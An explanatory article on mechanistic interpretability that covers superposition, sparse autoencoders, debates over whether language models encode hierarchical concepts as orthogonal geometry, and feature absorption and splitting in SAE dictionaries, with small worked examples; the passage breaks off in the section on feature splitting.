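# How interpretability methods divide neural network representations into parts and wholes

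## What it means to split a representation into parts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the network produces the right outputs. The network works in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every small piece of the input, such as a word fragment (a token) in a language model or a patch of pixels in an image model. This list, called an activation, is a vector, so one can treat it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry, often hundreds or thousands in total. Later layers work from these activations, so the activations must contain, in some form, whatever the network has extracted from its input.

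Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what networks do in terms of their internals. Researchers usually start by breaking these internals into smaller pieces that a person can study one at a time, and they have tried many kinds of piece. Some methods return a plain list of pieces, while others return a structure in which pieces sit inside or under other pieces. In both cases, it is hard to know whether the result reflects how the network is organized or only how the method works.

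Researchers want to divide networks into parts because nobody designed the mechanisms they are trying to understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, which can produce solutions quite unlike a human's. One of its examples is a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It used a Fourier transform, which researchers discovered only in retrospect. The paper describes reverse engineering as decomposing the network, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. If the test fails, either the proposal or the decomposition has to change. Researchers hope to use the results for practical purposes such as monitoring a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing a mechanism, or predicting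 behaviour in situations nobody has tried. All of these uses depend on dividing the network "at its joints", because describing a part carefully does not correct a bad division.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

The obvious parts are the ones the architecture supplies. A neuron is one entry of an activation, and some neurons have a clear meaning. For example, many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to curves. But many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, are also polysemantic according to Sharkey and colleagues, and whole layers are too coarse.

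The entries of an activation may depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. The standard example is the residual stream of a transformer, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. One could multiply that vector by any invertible matrix and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and the model would be the same, but the vector's entries would be different. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore reserve the word "neuron" for layers where something makes the axes special, usually a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Even in those layers, features need not line up with the axes.

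The common alternative is to look for directions. On this view a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and to each feature there belongs a direction in activation space. The activation is then a weighted sum:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ measures how strongly the feature is present. In a well-known example from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The claim is only that the step from features to activation is a sum. Detecting a feature, such as whether a text is in French, can take any amount of nonlinear computation. Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish the weak claim that some concepts are directions, which has considerable support, from the strong claim that all are, which is false for some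 models.

The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues reject defining it as any function of the input, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. Counting only properties that people understand would exclude any that a network has discovered but people have not. Their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular.

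If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 1,000 dimensions could hold at most 1,000 features. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than this by using directions that overlap slightly. The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlap causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

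*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. The readout takes the positive part of h as the first feature and the positive part of −h as the second. This is correct unless both features are on, in which case h is zero and the readout misses both. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are on once in 10,000 inputs on average. The expected squared error over the two features is then 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for keeping one feature perfectly and dropping the other. Sharing gives a lower error only because the features are sparse (rarely on) and the readout is nonlinear. No linear readout recovers more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

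Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in small trained networks. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always on, the network represented the two most important at right angles and discarded the rest. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from these toy networks to real ones.

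Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, although people often cite polysemantic neurons as proof of it. For example, if two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature to a chosen accuracy.

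### The sparse autoencoder

Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, so they cannot list all the features of a layer in superposition. Researchers can list them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the network they want to explain. The SAE learns a feature dictionary, which is a long list of directions, a few of which add up to any given activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) treats this as an old problem from signal processing, that of recovering unknown vectors when each observed vector is a sparse combination of them.

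An SAE has two halves. The encoder looks at the activation x and decides how strongly each dictionary entry, or latent, should fire:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, so most latents can stay off. The decoder adds up the directions of the latents that fired, which are the columns of W_dec:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

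The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, grows with the strengths, and the researcher sets its weight, λ. Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every dictionary direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same encoder, decoder and pair of loss terms.

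Researchers use the L1 penalty to reduce L0, the average number of latents active on one input. But the penalty grows with the strength of each activation, so it also pulls every active latent towards zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and researchers set the sparsity directly by choosing k.

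A small example with a two-dimensional activation and three latents shows how reconstruction works. The activation is x = (3, 4.1), and the dictionary holds "blue" with direction (1, 0), "circle" with direction (0, 1) and "blue circle" with direction (0.6, 0.8). The encoder has no biases and scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with x, which gives 3, 4.1 and 5.08. If all three latents fired with these scores, the decoder would return about (6.05, 8.16), which is about twice x, because "blue circle" overlaps with the other two directions and adds the same content again. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the highest-scoring latent, "blue circle", so the decoder returns 5.08 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.05, 4.06), with a squared error near 0.004.

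Combining "blue" at 3 with "circle" at 4.1 gives an exact reconstruction, but it needs two active latents. Under an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1, its total loss is 0.71, compared with about 0.51 for "blue circle" at 5.08. (Because of shrinkage, the loss for "blue circle" is lowest at 5.03, a little below the 5.08 that reconstructs best.) The sparsity term therefore favours the compound entry even if the network actually added a blue direction to a circle direction. The same pressure leads to feature absorption, in which a general latent doesn't activate on inputs where a more specific latent represents its content instead.

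The method finds some latents that people can recognise. Cunningham and colleagues describe one from the small Pythia language models that fires mostly on apostrophes. Deleting it lowers the model's score for a following "s" more than for any other token. It does not fire on the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't", which other latents cover. Gao and colleagues scaled the approach to a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute, which is a large loss. They chose the dictionary's size, so it is not an estimate of how many features GPT-4 has. They also note that lower error at a given sparsity is not a goal in itself, since an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own entry,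 without explaining anything.

### Flat lists, nested structures and segments

A standard SAE produces a flat decomposition, a list of parts with no stated relations among them. This is because its training loss doesn't depend on the order of the latents and has no term for whether one latent is a special case or a component of another. A nested decomposition adds such relations. Researchers can look for them among the latents after training, or build levels into the training itself. If they build levels in, finding levels afterwards is weak evidence that the network itself had any.

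A dictionary also differs from a segmentation, which divides a thing into pieces so that each element belongs, wholly or mostly, to one piece. Cutting a photograph into sky, road and car is a segmentation because each pixel goes to only one of them. Some interpretability methods segment activations into regions of the space, and others segment the network's units into groups. The entries in a dictionary, by contrast, overlap and add together. One activation might be 3 parts "French" and 2 parts "legal text", and each of those entries also helps to build thousands of other activations. It matters which of the two a method produces, because the question of which piece something belongs to usually has no answer for a dictionary.

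### Three kinds of nesting

People use the word "hierarchy" for at least three relations that have little to do with each other.

In a kind-of relation, the specific concept (the child) implies the general one (the parent). For example, every poodle is a dog. If a network has a latent for each concept, the dog latent should be active whenever the poodle latent is. Children of the same parent tend to exclude one another, since a purebred dog can't be both a poodle and a terrier.

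A wheel is part of a car, but either can appear without the other. A wheel may be detached from any car, and a car seen from directly above may show no wheels. Parts of the same whole also tend to appear together, as wheels do with doors and windscreens, whereas kinds exclude each other. A procedure that searches for pairs in which B fires only when A does is therefore well suited to poodles and dogs, but could easily miss wheels and cars.

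Components can also sum to a whole. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is the sum of a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). It is also the sum of a matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5) and one with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Both splits are exact, so arithmetic alone doesn't determine which is right. The same ambiguity arises when a method breaks a network's weights into parameter components, and these components need not represent kinds of things or parts of an object.

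Some evidence suggests that language models do not represent "part of" as one uniform relation. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) reports only hints of a general linear encoding of the part-whole relation in two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The structure was more coherent within a class, such as parts of vehicles or parts of mammals, and seemed to come mostly from what the wholes have in common. This is a single study of a fairly old model, but it is a reason not to assume that a geometry found for kinds will also hold for parts.

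### Parts that are themselves objects

Neural networks have a hierarchy of features. Early layers of an image classifier respond to edges and curves, and later layers combine these into responses to snouts and then to dogs. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) argues that this differs from a part-whole hierarchy, in which every part and whole is an object with its own separate representation, and the relation "is part of" can hold between any two objects. In the paper's example, a house has a roof and walls, and the walls have windows and a door. *SynDaCaTE* (2025), a synthetic dataset for testing whether models can represent parts and wholes, describes every object, part or whole, by its class (what type of thing it is) and its pose (its position, size, rotation and so on). A snout detector does not give a separate record for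 each snout or identify which dog the snout belongs to.

The underlying problem is binding, the joining of features that belong to the same thing. Suppose a network represents an image by switching on features for colour and shape. A red apple and a green pear would switch on red, green, apple and pear, and so would a green apple and a red pear. Greff and colleagues call this the "superposition catastrophe", a much older use of the word than the one above. Superposition in the earlier sense arises when there are more features than dimensions, but the superposition catastrophe can happen even when there are dimensions to spare, because the network has no record of which feature goes with which object. A flat dictionary could therefore recover all four features perfectly and still not show which fruit was which colour.

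There is also not always a single correct set of objects to find. A stack of chairs is one object to someone moving furniture but several to someone counting seats. These two descriptions fit into one tree, with the chairs inside the stack. But a page of text can be divided into lines or into sentences, and neither division nests inside the other. Greff and colleagues therefore distinguish segmentation, a fixed split of the input, from what they call segregation, a process that forms objects to suit the context and the task.

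*How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021) gives a reason why such trees are hard for an ordinary neural network to represent. Each image has its own tree. A conventional program would set aside memory for each node (this face, this nose, that nostril) and store pointers between the nodes. A neural network cannot do the same by assigning a new group of neurons to each node, because what a neuron does depends on its weights, and the weights cannot change from one image to the next.

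One solution is to reserve a group of neurons in advance for every possible type of part in every region of the image, then activate the few that apply. Hinton and others had built such models, calling the groups "capsules", but he describes the solution as "rather cumbersome". It also requires deciding whether similar parts should share a capsule, and either choice has a drawback. If a car headlight and an eye share one, the network cannot use that capsule to determine whether the whole is a car or a face. Separate capsules prevent the network from using the similarity between how a headlight fits into a car and how an eye fits into a face.

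Hinton's proposal, GLOM, gives every location in an image a stack of vectors, one for each level of the part-whole tree, such as nostril, nose, face and person. The network repeatedly replaces each vector with a weighted average of its old value, predictions from the levels above and below, and similar vectors at the same level in nearby locations.

For a still image, GLOM's vectors should settle into islands of near-identical values. All locations on one nose would have nearly the same vector at the nose level, and all locations on the face would have nearly the same vector at the face level, so the nose island would lie inside the face island. GLOM would represent the tree through these nested islands, with one segmentation of the image per level, so no neuron has to stand for a node.

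Hinton opens the paper by saying that it does not describe a working system. Five years later, Modi and Rawat write in *Modern GLOM* (2026) that an implementation has remained elusive. They list partial results, including islands of agreement in a video transformer trained only for recognition. They also propose their own design, but leave the quantitative results to a later paper. In doing so, they drop their earlier system's assumption that successive transformer layers encode the levels of a part-whole hierarchy without special training.

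## Whether nested concepts have a nested geometry

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that a language model stores categories in a nested arrangement even before anyone trains a dictionary on it. On their account, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a step at right angles to it, and the vector for "dog" adds a further step at right angles to both. If they are right, a flat list of directions for "animal", "mammal" and "dog" leaves out structure that the network has.

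They study the end of the model, where it turns its final activation into probabilities for the next token. The model has one vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding, and it scores a token by the dot product of that vector with the final activation. If λ(x) is the final activation for a text x and γ(y) is the unembedding of token y, then

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

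where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Adding a vector v to the activation changes the log-odds between two tokens by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₂)), and the change is the same for every text. At this layer, the geometry of the unembeddings therefore settles what any added vector will do to the output.

### Turning a concept into a vector

Park and colleagues associate a concept such as "animal" with the set of tokens that have that attribute. "Mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because its tokens are a subset of the animal tokens. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without changing the other, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes.

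A direction represents "animal" if adding any positive amount of it to the final activation makes animal words more likely without affecting concepts that are causally separable from "animal" or subordinate to it. The condition on subordinate concepts is new in this paper. Without it, a direction that favoured mammals over birds could count as the animal direction, even though it would be a blend of "animal" and "mammal".

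So every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal direction, because otherwise adding that direction would change the relative probability of "dog" and "robin". All non-animal words must also share a single value, which Park and colleagues set to zero by moving the origin. The gap between the two values gives the direction a natural length. If g(y) is the unembedding of word y after a change of axes explained below, the concept vector ℓ satisfies ℓ·g(y) = ‖ℓ‖² for words in the category and ℓ·g(y) = 0 for all others. They expect the values in a trained model to cluster tightly around these two rather than match them exactly.

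The change of axes matters because the axes here, like those of the residual stream, are arbitrary, and so are the angles between vectors. Park and colleagues therefore look for axes in which causally separable concepts are at right angles, and call the resulting dot product the causal inner product. They estimate it by whitening, which means subtracting the average unembedding and rescaling the space so that the vocabulary has equal spread in every direction.

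A two-dimensional example shows where the right angles come from. Suppose that after the change of axes "dog" is at (4, 4), "robin" is at (4, −4) and "oak" is at (0, 0). The animal vector needs the same product with "dog" and "robin", so its second entry is zero, and matching the product to the squared length makes it (4, 0). The mammal vector needs a product of zero with "robin", which makes it (4, 4), and the bird vector is (4, −4) for the same reason. The steps from parent to child are then

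mammal − animal = (0, 4)

bird − animal = (0, −4)

and both are at right angles to (4, 0). Adding the animal vector to the final activation raises the scores of "dog" and "robin" by 16 each and leaves the score of "oak" alone. Animals become more likely, but the odds between "dog" and "robin" stay the same.

The result depends on how the axes are scaled. If "dog" were at (4, 3) and "robin" at (4, −3), the animal vector would still be (4, 0), but the mammal vector would be (2.88, 3.84). The cosine between the animal vector and the step from it to the mammal vector would be −0.28 instead of zero. Stretching the second axis by a third would restore the right angle.

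Park and colleagues prove the general version, assuming that the concept vectors exist. The parent vector is at right angles to the difference between any child's vector and its own, and to the difference between any two of its children. The difference between two parents, such as "animal" and "plant", is at right angles to the difference between two kinds of animal. They also prove that sibling categories form a simplex (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and so on). Park, Choe and colleagues give the condition for this in *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, a poster on the same work. Some activation must produce each possible set of probabilities for the categories. If "trout" were exactly halfway between "dog" and "robin", its score would always be the average of theirs, so the model could never make it the most likely of the three.

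### The WordNet test

WordNet is a database that arranges sets of English synonyms, called synsets, by the kind-of relation. Park and colleagues gave each synset all the words that fall anywhere below it, and added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the synsets with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They report largely similar results for LLaMA-3-8B.

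They estimated each concept's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the concept's words have nearly the same value and are well separated from the rest of the vocabulary. They fitted the vector to 70% of the concept's words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a value of 1 for members and 0 for other words, and the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, the held-out members also fell to about 0. So for most WordNet noun concepts, a single direction captures something the words have in common, including words not used in the fitting.

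They then added the difference between two parent concepts to the final activation and measured the change in log-odds between pairs of words. The theory predicts a large change for pairs that differ in the parent concept and none for pairs that differ only in the child concept.

| Difference added | Change for parent pairs | Child pairs | Change for child pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal, reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
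| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal, food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete, player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the prediction, although the standard deviations show that the log-odds changed for many individual child pairs. As a causal test of the hierarchy, this adds little to the geometry, because the change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembeddings. One could calculate every entry without giving the model any text.

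To test the main claim, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent vector and the vector from that parent to its child. The cosines were close to zero across the noun hierarchy.

### Random groupings of words

A cosine near zero is weak evidence of a nested geometry if it would have occurred anyway, as *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique from 2024, argues. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n. Gemma-2B's unembeddings have 2,048 dimensions, so the cosine between random directions is typically about 0.02 in magnitude. Whitening also pushes the token vectors closer to right angles with each other.

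The critics start with an extreme case, in which a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening then makes all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, so any made-up hierarchy passes the test. They invent a category "blegg" containing the tokens a, b and c, with a subcategory "lant" containing only a. They mistakenly take the blegg vector to be the sum of the three token vectors, which gives an inner product of −2 with the step from "blegg" to "lant". Under the length rule in Park and colleagues' definition, the blegg vector is the average instead, which makes the product exactly 0, so the objection still holds.

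Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens, far more than its 2,048 dimensions, so the argument holds only approximately there. The critics also ran the original code on a set of emotion words, on five categories of about 100 unrelated objects each, and on an untrained, random unembedding matrix. All three gave plots much like the originals. They especially doubted the result for emotion words, where joy looked perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

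Park replied, apparently to an earlier and shorter version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. He pointed out that the emotion plot did not use an estimated vector for joy. When he estimated vectors for sadness and joy from the critics' word lists, the cosine between them was 0.22. This is about ten times the typical value for random directions, and it is positive, as expected for two sibling concepts that share an "emotion" component. But he agreed that the first version of the paper had too few baselines, and a second version added more.

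One new baseline replaces the true parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine is then far from zero. This is expected, because unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. When two perpendicular vectors have equal length, the step from one to the other has a cosine of −0.71 with the vector it starts from. High dimension alone therefore makes unrelated concepts fail this test.

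The more serious worry is that the parent's word list contains the child's. Suppose all token vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length one, and a concept vector is the average of its words' vectors. The vector for a parent with 100 words then has a squared length of 1/100. Its dot product with the average of any 50 of those words is also 1/100, so the difference between the child and parent vectors is exactly perpendicular to the parent vector, whatever the words mean. The shuffled unembeddings in the new version of the paper likewise gave cosines near zero, even though they had no meaningful categories.

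Park and colleagues therefore estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so that a parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. In the idealised case above, the parent's vector now averages 70 words and the child's averages 35, of which usually only 24 or 25 are among the parent's 70. This gives a cosine of about −0.24. The cosine for the shuffled unembeddings did move to around −0.2, while the cosine for the real ones stayed near zero, probably because real animal words share a large common component, so any large sample of them has almost the same average.

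This is the paper's best evidence that the right angles depend on what the words mean. The longer critique does not discuss it, but is still right about the plots and about any test that uses complete word lists, because made-up categories pass those too.

The simplex claim has weaker support. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which almost never happens in 2,048 dimensions, and the critics found simplices for their nonsense categories, as expected. Park replies that the contribution was to give concept vectors a length, from which the shape follows, and that in practice the tokens are slightly scattered around the corners. He does not defend the simplex as a discovery about trained models.

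A simplex also need not come from a hierarchy. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews earlier work on "neural collapse", in which the categories of an ordinary classifier converge to the corners of a simplex at the final layer. Later studies extended this result to next-token prediction, which they treated as a kind of classification. On that account, training a model to tell categories apart is enough to produce a simplex.

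### Hierarchy from word statistics

Even if the right angles reflect meaning, they may not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) derive a similar geometry from how often words appear near each other. They begin with word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. These vectors depend on how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict.

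Nava and Wyart measured this table for words in WordNet and found that the average value falls roughly exponentially with distance in the WordNet hierarchy. For example, "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism". They then proved that if the value is positive, depends only on this distance, and decreases as it grows, the main directions of variation among the word vectors separate the broad branches before the fine ones.

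Their example has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The curve they fitted is f(d) = 1.967·e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of links between two words. Apart from a direction that has the same sign for every word, the direction with the most variation separates plants from animals. Its eigenvalue, which measures how much the word vectors vary along it, is about 2.7. The directions that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees have eigenvalues of about 1.8 each. The broad split has a larger eigenvalue because many more word pairs contribute to it than to either fine split.

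They tested the prediction on trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. Both the word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembeddings matched the predicted directions much better than shuffled words did. The match for Gemma held with and without whitening, so whitening cannot have caused it.

Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test of the step from parent to child, including the independent 70% samples. They ran it on Gemma and on artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve and the WordNet tree. In both cases the cosines were close to zero for true parents and clearly away from zero for shuffled ones. Because no language model produced the artificial vectors, passing this test is not evidence that a model has a mechanism for hierarchies. The cosines were not exactly zero even in the artificial vectors, which contain no noise, and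 this is a reason to treat the right angle as an approximation.

The theory covers word2vec, though, and Nava and Wyart leave open how a transformer develops the same geometry during training. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) offers some related evidence. In training on a simplified set of children's stories, broad categories emerged faster than specific ones. Combining the two strongest directions picked out verbs, and adding more directions split the words into finer groups.

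### Inside the middle layers

All the tests on Gemma above use unembeddings, which have one fixed vector per token. Most feature dictionaries work on context-dependent activations from the middle of a network. Park and colleagues say that their way of choosing the axes works only for the final layer, and that the geometry of the internal layers is an open question. Methods that apply the orthogonality idea to activations, such as Matching Pursuit SAEs, therefore cannot rely on the theorem.

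*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses this gap. It notes that a single layer contains only a small part of what a model represents, and that single-token vectors cannot cover examples like "Babe Ruth is a baseball player", where the names are several tokens long. Its method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, looks for hierarchies across layers. Nava and Wyart cite it for the finding that a linear transformation can predict a general concept's representation from a specific one's in a model's hidden activations. This is evidence that the middle layers contain information about hierarchy in an accessible form. The finding is a weaker claim than orthogonality, since a linear transformation can map "poodle" to "dog" whatever the angle between them.

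### Telling use from statistics

Nava and Wyart write that the geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their evidence concerns where the geometry could come from. A model could learn it from word statistics and then rely on it when reasoning about animals, or never use it beyond choosing plausible words. The angles would be the same in both cases, so measuring more of them will not show which is true.

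A causal intervention in a middle layer could test whether a model uses a nested representation or whether the nested arrangement is only a by-product of word statistics. Suppose a prompt introduces an invented word with the sentence "A dax is a kind of bird." The word never appeared near "bird" or "animal" in the training text, so any bird or animal component in its activation must come from the sentence. If the model uses a nested representation, removing the bird-specific component should damage its answer to whether a dax has feathers but not its answer to whether a dax breathes. Removing the animal component should damage the answer about breathing, both for the dax and for familiar animals. If the arrangement is only a by-product, neither removal should have this selective effect.

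Words that are associated but not taxonomically related would make a useful control. "Dog" presumably appears near "leash" more often than near "vertebrate", but a leash is not a kind of dog. If removing the supposed parent component changed answers about leashes as much as answers about backbones, the component would be encoding association rather than the kind-of relation. Ambiguous words, which Nava and Wyart excluded, would also help. The activation for "bat" should contain the animal component in a sentence about caves but not in one about baseball. Neither Park and colleagues nor Nava and Wyart ran such tests, so their results leave open whether a model uses the hierarchy in its word vectors to reason.

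## How a flat dictionary distorts nested concepts

If a model represents "dog" by adding a vector to its representation of "animal", as Park and colleagues propose, an SAE trained on that model may still not learn a clean latent for each concept. Every input that contains the dog feature also contains the animal feature, so the SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by using one latent for both instead of two.

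### Why sparsity and nesting conflict

Suppose a parent feature has direction p and its child has direction c, where p and c are perpendicular unit vectors. Of 100 inputs that contain the parent, 75 have activation p, and the other 25, which also contain the child, have activation p + c. The SAE has two latents and no biases.

The dictionary {p, c} matches the features. It needs one latent on each of the 75 inputs that contain p alone and two on each of the 25 that contain both p and c, for a total of 125 activations. The dictionary {p, (p + c)/√2} also reconstructs every input exactly but needs only one latent per input, for a total of 100. Its parent latent does not activate on 25 of the 100 inputs that contain the parent.

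The following encoder produces this behaviour. Each output is the dot product of the encoder row with the activation.

| Latent | Encoder row | Output on p | Output on p + c | Decoder direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | p − c | 1 | 0 | p |
| Child | √2c | 0 | √2 | (p + c)/√2 |

On p + c, the child latent alone returns √2 × (p + c)/√2, which is exactly p + c. The parent latent's encoder now contains an exception ("parent, unless child"), but its decoder direction is still the pure parent direction, so checking only the decoder direction would not reveal the exception.

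Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this fault feature absorption and proved a general version. They consider a range of SAEs between the two dictionaries above, with a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent's encoder row is p − δc, and the child's decoder direction is c + δp. On the input p + c, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, so the decoder returns

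(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

for every δ. The strengths on that input add up to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, and the reconstruction doesn't get any worse.

Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only the SAEs within this range, so it does not establish that the best possible SAE absorbs. The proof also lets the child's decoder direction be longer than one. If all directions must have length one, the child latent has to fire at √2 instead of 1, and the total penalty over the 100 inputs falls from 125 to about 110 instead of 100. That is still the lowest penalty for exact reconstruction in this small example, because the strengths of latents with length-one directions must add up to at least the length of the activation. TopK SAEs have the same problem, because with k = 1 the absorbing dictionary can reconstruct p + c but the dictionary {p,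 c} cannot.

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could occur only alongside a more common one (the parent), the SAE learned the absorbing arrangement for that pair and still recovered the other two. If the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent activated less strongly when both were present, instead of not activating at all.

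### The first-letter test

To look for absorption in a language model, researchers need a concept that they know is present or absent in each input. Chanin and colleagues used spelling. The token "short" always starts with S, so the concept "short" is a child of the concept "starts with S".

The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new token for the model to complete in the same way. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction, on the activations at the new token. They trained the probes on 80% of the tokens and ran the experiments on the rest. They used each probe's direction as a proxy for the feature's true direction and picked the latent whose encoder row was closest to it. The SAEs came mostly from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had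 about 16,000 or 65,000 latents with a wide range of L0. The researchers also trained their own SAEs on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

No SAE matched the probes. When L0 was low, the first-letter latents rarely fired on wrong tokens but missed many right ones. When L0 was high, they missed fewer right tokens but fired on more wrong ones.

One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which drops when a detector misses right tokens or flags wrong ones, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", and a latent for variants of that word fired instead. This second latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

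Setting the "short" latent to zero damaged the model's spelling of that token far more than removing any other latent. When the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent and repeated the test, the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model's answer depended on the information about the letter S inside the latent rather than on the rest of the latent.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which the letter's main latents were all inactive. For each of these tokens, they estimated how much removing each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter. They counted the token as a case of absorption if one latent's effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0 and that latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number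 of these cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. This fits the example above, because a wider dictionary has more room for latents that respond to single words, and a stricter limit on active latents makes each saved activation more valuable. The rate also varied a lot between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it doesn't count cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents absorb the feature together.

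The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to another token. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later version that checks how much each latent contributes to the probe direction instead of removing the latent. This version works in every layer, but it no longer provides causal evidence.

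*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) disputes that the absorbing latents are children. In the six TopK SAEs with the most absorption, none of the absorbing latents fell inside its parent latent. This would happen even if the concepts were nested, because absorption stops the parent latent from firing where the child fires. But about half of the absorbing latents' tokens did not start with the right letter. One latent that absorbed S fired on 4,379 tokens, and only 56% of them began with S. The "short" latent is a true child, but many absorbing latents seem to represent concepts that only overlap with the letter. If so, an absorbed token doesn't show that the two concepts are nested.

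### Feature splitting

A general latent can also disappear completely as a dictionary grows. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first described this as feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where they trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer transformer. The dictionary with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 had three, one each for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that decodes into readable text, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

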